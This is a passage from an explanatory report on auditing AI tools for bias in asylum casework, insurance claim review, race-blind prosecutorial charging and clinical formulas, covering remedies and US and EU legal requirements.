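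That last result may not apply to the Home Office's tool, even though the tool doesn't recommend a decision. The participants could disregard the flag because they could read the description of the call next to it, whereas a caseworker who relies on a summary can't weigh a threat that the summary left out.

Doctors can also make mistakes when they have all the evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in nine written cases with chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models used in the study, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

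| Help given to the clinicians | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used, which should have exposed the biased models. But they recovered only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

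Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those given AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The errors did not target any group of patients.

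People may follow a biased model's recommendations even when the bias is extreme. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time.

The most encouraging result comes from *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance* (2025), in which Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. After the doctors saw GPT-4's answers, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The gap between the patients hardly changed. Good advice can therefore help both groups, but the study did not test whether doctors would resist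 biased advice, because GPT-4's answers were not designed to be biased.

All these participants worked on invented cases. People may take more care when someone's life depends on the answer, or less if they have a backlog. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of 252 asylum decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work. Hurried caseworkers probably miss some of the tool's errors, and an office can measure how many by planting known errors in summaries of closed cases and giving the summaries to caseworkers as a training exercise. It can then compare the share of errors they catch for each nationality.

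### Insurers' review of medical records

The best-known allegations about US health insurers' review software concern nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. Families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the tool to override doctors and end payments too early. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, people were involved in the decisions but had little freedom to disagree with the tool's predictions. In February 2025 a judge let part of the case go ahead without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

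The lawsuit's most quoted figure is a 90% error rate for the tool, based on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals are strong evidence that those 180 patients should have received payment, but they are poor evidence about the other 99,800 denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

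Other evidence shows harm without tying it to AI. The US health department's inspector general had doctors re-examine a sample of June 2019 denials by Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public insurance for older people. The inspector general reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests for prior approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious, but changes in the requests or in company policy could also have raised the rate.

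Human sign-off can be nearly meaningless as a check. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software, which was not a language model, matched diagnoses with treatments. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster.

*Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) studied about 1.5 million patients and found that those with the lowest incomes had 43% higher odds of a denial than those with the highest. Asian, Black and Hispanic patients also had more denials than White patients. The study didn't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest. Insurers' AI review tools could plausibly harm some groups more than others, but no published study appears to have measured whether they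 treat groups differently.

Appeals can create a gap between groups even if the model is equally accurate for both. Suppose 30% of denials are wrong in each of two groups, and every appeal against a wrong denial succeeds. If the first group appeals half of its wrong denials and the second appeals a tenth, 15% of the first group's denials remain wrong, compared with 27% of the second group's. To measure the gap, an insurer could draw denials at random from each group, including those that nobody appealed, and have independent doctors apply the coverage rules without seeing the model's answer.

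### A monitoring routine

An office can't investigate a gap later if it didn't keep the records, so monitoring has to start with the log.

| What to log for each case | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether an update changed the output |
| Source record, every output and every correction | What the model got wrong and who noticed |
| Nationality, sex, age, interview language and use of an interpreter | Which groups have more errors |
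| Source pages the caseworker opened | Whether people check the output |
| Decision, any later withdrawal and appeal result | Whether errors are followed by harm |

The first row matters because hosted models can change without notice, as the Open Rights Group warned about the asylum tools. The office can keep a fixed set of closed cases from every large group, rerun them after each change to the model or prompt, and compare the results before using the new version on live claims.

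Specialists should then check a random sample of live outputs from each group every month. As in tests before rollout, they should read the source record first. They can combine nationalities with few cases by interview language or sample them over a longer period. Checking extra cases that ended in refusal also makes sense, because a missing fact can do the most harm there, as long as the auditor weights the results to reflect all cases.

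If the Home Office checked 100 summaries a month from each of six groups, at about 72 minutes per transcript, the checks would take roughly 720 hours a month. If the tool saves 23 minutes on each of 17,515 cases a month, it saves about 6,700 hours, so the checks would use up about 11% of the saving.

Before it sees any results, the office should decide what would make it stop using the tool. For example, it could tolerate serious omissions in 5% of summaries and stop using the tool for a group if specialists find them in 12 or more of the 100 summaries they check for that group in a month. If the true rate is 5%, chance alone would trigger this rule only 0.4% of the time, or about once every three years across the six groups. If the true rate is 15%, the rule would trigger in about 84% of months. Some failures, such as an invented policy document or an omitted account of torture, justify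 an immediate investigation regardless of the count, and caseworkers can go back to reading transcripts unaided in the meantime.

Error counts still don't show whether the tool changes decisions. To test that, the Home Office could withhold the summary from a random 10% of cases and compare them with the rest. For a nationality with 1,750 cases a month and a grant rate of about half, the test would need about five months to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point change in the grant rate. The Home Office could still start this test, though it would have been easiest before every caseworker had the tool. Appeal results would help too, but Tuckett found that since changing computer systems, the Home Office had been unable to send them back to the units that made the decisions.

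The person a file describes is often the best judge of what its summary left out. Asylum claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary. Norris told Parliament that the department doesn't release details of its processes or tools to claimants and that AI had not changed this. Under a better procedure, the department would tell claimants that a model wrote the summary and give them and their lawyers a copy before the decision, in a language the claimants can read, with each statement linked to its place in the transcript. Claimants would have a fixed time to reply, and the caseworker would have to read any correction and record a response. The hotel cleaner with the numb leg could use the same procedure in her disability claim to point out that her summary includes two missed appointments but not the scan.

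Corrections should not replace the monthly sample. People who have a lawyer, read well or feel safe challenging an official will send more corrections, so an office that counted only these could conclude that the summaries were worst for the claimants best able to complain.

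## Reducing the bias an audit finds

An office that finds a gap between groups can switch to a different model or change the prompt, the documents, the cut-off score, the training or the model's internal features, listed here roughly from least to most expensive. Any of these changes can leave some people worse off, so the office has to rerun the audit afterwards and check each group's results as well as the gap.

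### Another model or another prompt

Switching models is often the cheapest remedy. A council that summarised care notes with Gemma could have avoided the gender gap in its summaries by choosing Llama 3. But if an office tests many models and picks the one with the smallest measured gap, its choice depends partly on random measurement error. If ten models all have a true gap of 5 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the smallest measured gap will average only about 0.4 points. The office should therefore retest the chosen model on new documents.

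Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested this on six leading models of late 2025, using two invented epilepsy cases. The diagnosis case described a patient who had fallen, shaken and lost consciousness three times, and the correct answer was epilepsy. The treatment case described a patient who had a seizure despite taking medication, and the correct answer was to adjust the medication. Each case had an affluent version, such as a male banker from Texas, and a marginalised version, such as an undocumented Mexican woman in dirty clothes. The models answered every version ten times, with and without an "inoculation", a sentence asking them to consider what the answer would be without any irrelevant facts.

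The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the affluent patient, then for the marginalised one.

| Model | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, inoculated | Treatment | Treatment, inoculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
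| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| Average | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

With the inoculation, the average gap fell from 45 points to 27 in diagnosis and from 25 to 8 in treatment, mostly because of Gemini and GPT-5.2. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap in either case, but it never correctly diagnosed either patient with epilepsy, so an office that chose a model by its gap alone could have chosen one that missed the diagnosis.

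Each percentage comes from ten answers to one case, so Sonnet's drop from 30% to 0% could easily be chance. Gemini's rise from 0% to 100% is too large for that to be likely, although a different case might give a different result. The paired patients also differed in sex, origin and wealth all at once, so it is unclear which of these affected the models' answers.

A further risk is that the inoculation doesn't specify what is irrelevant, so a model might ignore a patient's homelessness when recommending a drug that must be refrigerated. A narrower instruction avoids this but can overcorrect. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) told two small models not to make assumptions about patients based on their race. This reduced the difference between Black and white patients in four of five clinical tasks. In the fifth, finding signs of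 cocaine abuse in a patient's notes, the model answered "yes" too often for white patients.

### When a gap closes the wrong way

A remedy can also close a gap by levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served group. Suppose a tool checks two groups for a disease, and 100 people in each group have it.

| | Found in group A | Found in group B | Gap | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
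| Before | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Improve group B | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Meet in the middle | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Worsen group A | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |

All three changes remove the gap, but the last leaves 20 more people undiagnosed and helps nobody.

Something similar happened in the epilepsy cases, where inoculation cut Sonnet's treatment gap from 80 points to 10. Of those 70 points, 40 came from more correct answers for the marginalised patient and 30 from fewer for the affluent one. Grok's diagnosis gap went from 60 points in favour of the affluent patient to 10 points in favour of the marginalised patient, while its overall accuracy fell from 30% to 15%. Anyone who looked only at the gaps would count both changes as successes, though chance may explain part of each.

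Taking something from the better-served group is not levelling down when someone else gains it. A care programme with 100 places, for example, can admit more of the sicker Black patients only by admitting fewer of the healthier White ones.

### Race-blind charging in San Francisco and Yolo

Removing clues to a person's identity from a document takes more work than changing a prompt, because the clues are scattered through the text. The largest experiment with this kind of redaction is race-blind charging, in which a prosecutor initially decides whether to charge a suspect after reading a police report with the clues to race removed. This involves human readers, but an office could redact files the same way for a model.

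In 2019, San Francisco's district attorney tried hiding details that could reveal a person's race from prosecutors, working with the Computational Policy Lab, a research group then at Stanford. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool, which used word patterns, lists of streets and neighbourhoods, and software that recognises names. It removed stated race, hair and eye colour, people's names, and locations. It also removed the names of police officers, since a prosecutor might remember where an officer was stationed. Labels such as "Victim 1" let the prosecutor still follow who did what. The tool kept phrases such as "black jacket", where the colour describes clothing, and kept age and sex because these can matter to the charge.

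The prosecutor read the redacted report the morning after the arrest was booked and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw everything, including photographs and video, and made the final decision. A prosecutor who changed the preliminary decision had to explain why in writing.

To test the redaction, the researchers measured how well a person or a machine-learning model could guess from the file whether a Black suspect was involved. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean the guesses were no better than chance.

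| What the guesser saw | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the alleged crime (model) | 0.63 |
| Redacted report (person) | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Redacted report (model) | 0.75 |
| Everything except the race field (model) | 0.92 |

The scores after redaction should be compared with 0.63, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged crime. The Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* describes the result as close to the theoretical limit. The human reader's scores support that, but the model's do not. By the model's scores, redaction removed about 60% of the avoidable signal: (0.92 − 0.75) ÷ (0.92 − 0.63). There was also only one human reader, a member of the research team, and a prosecutor who has worked in the city for years might recognise more.

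There was little measured bias for the tool to remove. The researchers analysed six years of earlier charging decisions, adjusting for the alleged crime, past arrests, precinct and other factors. They found no significant difference in charging decisions between Black or Hispanic suspects and white suspects. This doesn't show that the decisions were fair, since the alleged crimes and past arrests could reflect biased policing.

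As expected, the pilot didn't clearly change charging. Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases they had reviewed blind and 52% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with blind review, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 1.4, which allows for a substantial effect either way. Assignment was not fully random, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the differences between racial groups generally small. But for Hispanic suspects, the charging rate was 68% with blind review and 51% without, a gap that was no longer significant after adjustment.

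The final decision differed from the blind one in 144 of 416 cases, or 35%. Prosecutors probably had good reasons for many of these changes, such as a new video. But race can also influence the decision at this stage, so an office should compare how often prosecutors change the blind decision for suspects of each race.

Yolo County adopted the lab's software in 2021 and was the first office to build it into its case-management system. Its district attorney, Jeff Reisig, said in Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021) that prosecutors did not seem to be changing their minds after learning a suspect's race. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that the county's data later showed no statistically significant difference in charging by race. It is unclear how small a difference that analysis could have detected.

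### California's mandate

Reisig's office helped draft a state law, which the governor signed in September 2022, according to the Daily Democrat's *District attorney announces two new criminal justice laws modeled after Yolo County* (2022). Since January 2025, the law has required every prosecutor's office in California to make an initial race-blind decision. The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) tell offices to remove stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour, but removing other clues is optional.

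The blind decision covers only whether to charge the suspect. Prosecutors choose the particular charges later, with access to the full file. This is a serious limitation. A study of 36,659 people in the federal system, cited by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, traced sentencing gaps between Black and white defendants mainly to prosecutors' choice of charges with mandatory minimum sentences.

The lab's current tool, bc2, extracts the text of a police report, including scanned pages, and then uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to find the narrative and redact it. A final check rejects any output that changes too much of the remaining text. Offices used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

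In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), the tool's developers, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states to test it. They had a stronger model look for missed clues in 1,067 of the reports and corrected its results with a sample of human labels. After redaction, 3.3% of narratives still contained something the state requires offices to remove, compared with 98.2% before. Earlier versions had failed nearly five times as often, and the developers found many of the errors through this testing. The standard is strict, since one missed name in a 10,000-word narrative counts as a failure. The San Francisco tool's result counts items rather than narratives. It caught 97% of the items it should have removed, but a narrative there had about 100 such items, so a typical one would have kept about three.

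Walia and colleagues also tested how well the redaction required by state law hides race. They tried to predict the arrested person's race from narratives redacted to the legal minimum, and again after bc2 had removed locations and more physical details. The extra redaction eliminated 43.1% of the predictive signal that the legal minimum left. An office that does only what the law requires therefore leaves prosecutors strong clues to race, such as the neighbourhood. Even bc2 leaves quoted speech, which can reveal a dialect.

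The law provided no funding. Poggio reports that offices using the lab's free tool spent about 20% more time on blind-reviewed cases. San Francisco, where the idea began, had not complied by July 2025 and said it needed about $1.4 million to do so.

Nobody has yet shown that race-blind charging makes charging fairer. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, and they now plan to include about 49,000 cases at five offices. Software assigns each case to blind or ordinary review. The main outcome is the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They will also check whether hiding names makes prosecutors less sympathetic and raises charging rates for everyone. In San Francisco, prosecutors wanted to charge 68% of suspects after reading the redacted report but charged only 57% in the end. This fits that possibility,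 but prosecutors may instead have expected the full file to contain more evidence.

No results from the trial appear to be public yet. The trial has an 81% chance of detecting an effect if the existing gap is 2.75 percentage points and blind review removes 90% of it. If the gap is smaller, as findings from San Francisco and Yolo suggest it may be, the trial could easily fail to detect a benefit.

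Some public defenders doubt that blinding can do much. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases still come from overpoliced, mostly Black and brown neighbourhoods. Blinding may even remove a safeguard. A prosecutor who knows that officers in one area often arrest Black men on weak evidence could treat a report from there with suspicion, but not if the suspect's race and the area are hidden.

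### Race in medical formulas

Removing race has had mixed effects in medicine too. The clearest case for removal is the old kidney equation, which multiplied Black patients' scores by 1.212. If patients can join a transplant list once their score falls to 20, the equation would have raised a Black patient's score from 18 to 21.8 and kept that patient off the list. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed transplants for years.

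Twelve health systems around Philadelphia stopped using race adjustments in four tools, including the kidney equation. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients then moved onto or up the transplant list. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. Because donor kidneys are scarce, other patients presumably waited longer, but the change is still an improvement if the old order was wrong. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly.

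Removing race from a heart disease calculator could have the opposite effect. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a calculator that gave Black patients a higher risk than other patients with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Suppose doctors offer statins at a risk of 8%, and a Black man with a true risk of 9% has the same test results as a man of another race with a true risk of 6%. If a formula without race gives both men 7.5%, the Black man would miss out on a drug he needs. But if his true risk is also 6%, he would avoid an unnecessary one.

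Race can still influence a decision after it is removed from a formula. According to the Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare step 3*, hospitals in one coalition hardly used the race-based calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, but found that race often influenced how staff counselled women anyway.

Race can also affect the ratings that a formula produces for hospitals and clinics. US Medicare officials stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that dropping race from the death-rate calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres look better or worse with no change in their care. Suppose two racial groups are the same size nationally, and 20% of patients in the first and 15% in the second die each year wherever they are treated.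 A centre with average care and 80% of its patients from the first group would have a death rate of 19%, but a formula without race would predict 17.5%. The centre would look about 9% worse than average, and patients might avoid it.

The counterargument is that adjusting for race can excuse bad care. If the first group dies more often because centres everywhere treat it worse, the adjusted formula counts that treatment as normal.

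Hiding a person's group therefore makes most sense when the group has no bearing on the right decision, or when it is a crude proxy for something staff can measure directly. Hiding it can conceal a need when the group reflects a real difference that nothing else in the record captures. The Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare step 4* responds to the objection that tools without race are less precise by saying that doctors should use relevant, evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories. That is a good answer where such factors exist and are in the record.

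An auditor needs to know each person's group even when that information is hidden from the reader. California hides race from prosecutors in the blind review but requires counties to keep racial data for researchers. An agency that stops collecting the data can no longer check whether the change helped. Redaction is much less practical for images, since models can recognise race from a small piece of an X-ray.

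### Separate cut-offs

If a model gives scores, a developer can use a different cut-off for each group. This works best when one group's scores are all too low. In the invented imaging example, everyone in group B scored half a point lower than comparable patients in group A. Lowering group B's cut-off from 1.16 to 0.66 raises its true positive rate from 63% to 80%, the same as group A's, and changes nothing for group A. Among 1,000 group B patients, of whom 100 have the disease, the model would find about 17 more cases but also wrongly flag about 67 more healthy people.

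In the large audit of chest X-ray models, many models had racial gaps in false positives but no significant gap in how well they ranked patients, which suggests that adjusting the cut-off could often help. But if a model ranks one group's patients less well, no cut-off can match both error rates across groups without making the other group's results worse. A cut-off that works at one hospital may also fail at another.

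The method requires each patient's group, which is hard to determine when the field is blank or the patient has mixed ancestry. Using race this way may also be unlawful, even when it helps the disadvantaged group. The method doesn't work for summaries, because they have no score to which a cutoff can be applied.

### Training for the group with the worst results

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose 90% of the training records belong to group A and 10% to group B, and a developer compares three models.

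| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average over all records | Average with equal weight per group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 9% | 25% | 10.6% | 17.0% | 25% |
| Model 3 | 19% | 19% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19% |

Ordinary training selects model 2, although it is the worst for group B. Reweighted training counts each group B record nine times as heavily as a group A record, which gives the groups equal weight overall, and it selects model 1. Worst-group training minimises the highest group error, usually by increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest error at that point in training. It selects model 3, which lowers group B's error by one point but nearly doubles group A's. A developer can avoid such trade-offs by limiting how much any group's error may rise.

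Both methods need reliable labels and enough records. If a group has only 50 records, heavy weights can make the model memorise those records instead of learning a general pattern. If doctors often missed a disease in that group, some sick patients will be labelled healthy, and heavy weights will make the model learn those errors more thoroughly.

Chest X-ray models trained to be fair at one hospital were not reliably fair at others. Retraining just the output layer of an image model takes fairly little computation, but retraining a large language model takes much more. An office that rents a language model may not be able to retrain it at all.

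### Editing the model's internal features

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list, h, as a combination of features, z, most of which are zero at any moment:

h ≈ Wz + b

W and b are numbers learned in training. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as "mentions of dialysis". A researcher can set an unwanted feature to zero, rebuild h and run the rest of the model.

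Ahsan and Wallace used autoencoders with about 16,000 features to study two small Gemma 2 models. In each model, they looked for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black or a white patient. In both, that feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

The researchers then strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a comparable feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race, so an auditor who only read them would have missed the cause. The researchers tuned the strength to get many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent, so these increases are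 not estimates of bias in normal use.

Removing the feature worked fairly well on the simple task of inventing a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No change | Anti-bias prompt | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

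The right target is the share among real patients. Some of these conditions are more common in Black patients, so a lower share is not necessarily better.

On more realistic tasks, removing features barely helped. The models read hospital notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or read a case and decided whether to give pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace removed seven race-related features from one model and nine from the other. This did not change the racial gap in three of the five tests and changed it only marginally in the other two. For fibroids, stating that the patient was Black instead of white multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.67 before the removal and about 1.58 after it.

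This is probably because information about race in a real note is spread across many features and mixed with medical facts, so removing all of it could also remove facts the model needs. The study covered only two small models and one hospital's records, and the method may work better on others. For now, sparse autoencoders look more useful for detecting that a model relies on race than for stopping it. Simply telling the model to ignore race reduced the gap in more tests.

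## What the law requires of users and developers

Some laws require an office to look for bias and others only forbid discrimination, but hardly any specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so no single test score can prove compliance. An office needs records of what it tested, what it found and what it did about it. The rules are also changing. The EU postponed its main requirements in July 2026. US agencies have withdrawn some rules and proposed to withdraw others, so a hospital should confirm the current text of a federal rule before relying on it.

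### Two kinds of discrimination

Document review can involve both kinds of discrimination under US law, disparate treatment and disparate impact. A prompt that tells a model to doubt claimants with Spanish names is disparate treatment. A length limit that is the same for everyone could have a disparate impact if it cuts more facts from disabled people's long files.

Under US employment law, where the doctrine began, a disparate-impact case has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a significant gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. If the employer does, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would do the job with less harm. An audit can supply error rates by group as evidence for the first step, the tool's overall accuracy for the second, and results from another model or prompt for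 the third. An identity-swap test is more useful for disparate-treatment claims, but most of those require proof of what the office intended, which the test doesn't provide.

Federal protections against disparate impact have weakened. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce disparate-impact rules made under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations, which cover the police forces, prosecutors and courts it funds.

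British and EU law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. An office can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it usually can't justify direct discrimination.

### Why separate cut-offs may be unlawful

In the invented imaging example, lowering group B's cut-off from 1.16 to 0.66 gave both groups the same true positive rate. But if one patient from each group scores 0.9, the software now flags only the patient from group B. If the groups are races, the software treats these two patients differently solely because of their race.

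The obvious defence is that these two patients aren't alike. Group B's scores are half a point too low, so if the disease is equally common in both groups, the group B patient is as likely to be ill as a group A patient who scores 1.4. That is a good medical argument, but it may not succeed in a US court. A public body that classifies people by race must show a compelling reason and use race no more than necessary, even when it means to help. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this test to a private university that takes federal money, and private hospitals that take federal money could face it too. In 1991 Congress banned employment test cut-offs that differ by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but no equivalent statute covers medical scores, so the question is still open for hospitals.

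US courts are less strict about sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores that took sex into account, partly because this made the scores more accurate. The EU's Court of Justice did not accept accuracy as a sufficient reason in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it struck down an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

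An office can sometimes avoid the problem by correcting for the cause of the gap. If group B's scores are low because more of its X-rays come from bedside machines, a separate cut-off for bedside images applies the same rule to every patient. A developer could also use race only to measure the gap during training, then give everyone one cut-off. This is probably safer because the finished tool never receives a patient's race, although a challenger could still argue that the developer chose the model for racial reasons.

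### US health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department applied this to "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). The term covers anything that supports a clinical decision, from a paper flowchart to a language model, including tools that insurers use to judge medical necessity.

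The rule's general ban took effect in July 2024. From May 2025, hospitals and insurers also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring a protected trait, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, but not those on decision tools.

The duty to identify tools has a large gap. The care-management algorithm that predicted cost never used race, so a hospital searching for race inputs would have missed it, although the general ban would still have applied. Free text is harder to classify, because a note that begins "a 54-year-old Black woman" gives a language model the patient's race even though the model has no field labelled "race". A cautious hospital would treat every tool that reads clinic notes as covered. A list of such tools, swap tests on the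 hospital's own records, error rates by group and a record of any changes would be good evidence of reasonable efforts. The department said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, so a small clinic could probably rely more on the developer's tests.

Federal certification rules for electronic health records were meant to help hospitals get fairness test results. From January 2025, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) required developers to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including whether it used race or language, how they had tried to make it fair, and any fairness results. For tools from other companies, the record software only had to provide space for these facts. The rule set no minimum for the fairness results. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping the disclosures. A hospital can protect itself by requiring the same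 disclosures in its purchase contracts.

Several states limit automated insurance denials:

| State | Main limit |
|---|---|
| California, from January 2025 | Only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. The tool must consider the patient's own circumstances, must not discriminate, and must be open to inspection |
| Texas, under a 2025 law | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part |
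| Arizona, from July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial on medical grounds and use independent judgment |

These state laws leave out many patients. Most Americans insured through an employer belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules instead, which require them to base decisions on the individual patient and to have a qualified clinician review a case before they deny it on medical grounds.

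Rules about who signs a denial are also easy to satisfy without careful review. ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, and a signature given that quickly would still meet such a rule. An insurer would have much better evidence of real review if it logged how long reviewers spent on each file and how often they overruled the tool.

A White House memo of April 2025, M-25-21, gave federal agencies such as Social Security a year to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI. The safeguards include testing before use, an assessment of the effects on civil rights, continued monitoring and a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the tool unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The hotel cleaner would benefit from these safeguards only if Social Security classed its summary tool as high-impact.

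### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, AI in a regulated product such as a medical device qualifies as high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Much software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Other systems qualify if their intended use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

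The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and the examples on its service desk show which AI systems it would classify as high-risk.

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency patients without a clinical assessment | Yes |
| Drafting a court's reasoning, or suggesting how precedents apply to a case | Yes |
| Selecting the key arguments from a hearing transcript | Possibly |
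| Sorting new claims by type of case | Usually exempt |
| Building a chronology from evidence, or transcribing a hearing | No |
| Scheduling medical appointments | No |

The list, as reprinted by Springlex, also covers tools that help officials examine asylum applications and assess the reliability of evidence. The draft guidelines count prosecutors and criminal courts as law enforcement authorities, so their tools for weighing evidence or predicting reoffending are high-risk. A tool that recommends charges would probably be high-risk too if it weighed evidence or predicted reoffending.

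A tool can be labelled high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a tool that alerts emergency call-takers to life-threatening calls, even though the call-taker decides what to do. This is stricter than the US test for federal agencies, which depends on whether the output is a principal basis for the decision.

Some of the exclusions are hard to defend. A chronology that omits a victim's first report to the police could mislead a judge as badly as a poor summary, yet the European Commission excludes chronologies because they organise facts without evaluating them. Private insurers' tools for reviewing claims also seem to fall outside the list, since the health insurance entry in Statewatch's *Annex I* covers only risk assessment and pricing.

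The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 July 2026, according to PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems*.

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since July 2026 | Wider permission to process sensitive data for bias testing |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
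| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices and other regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

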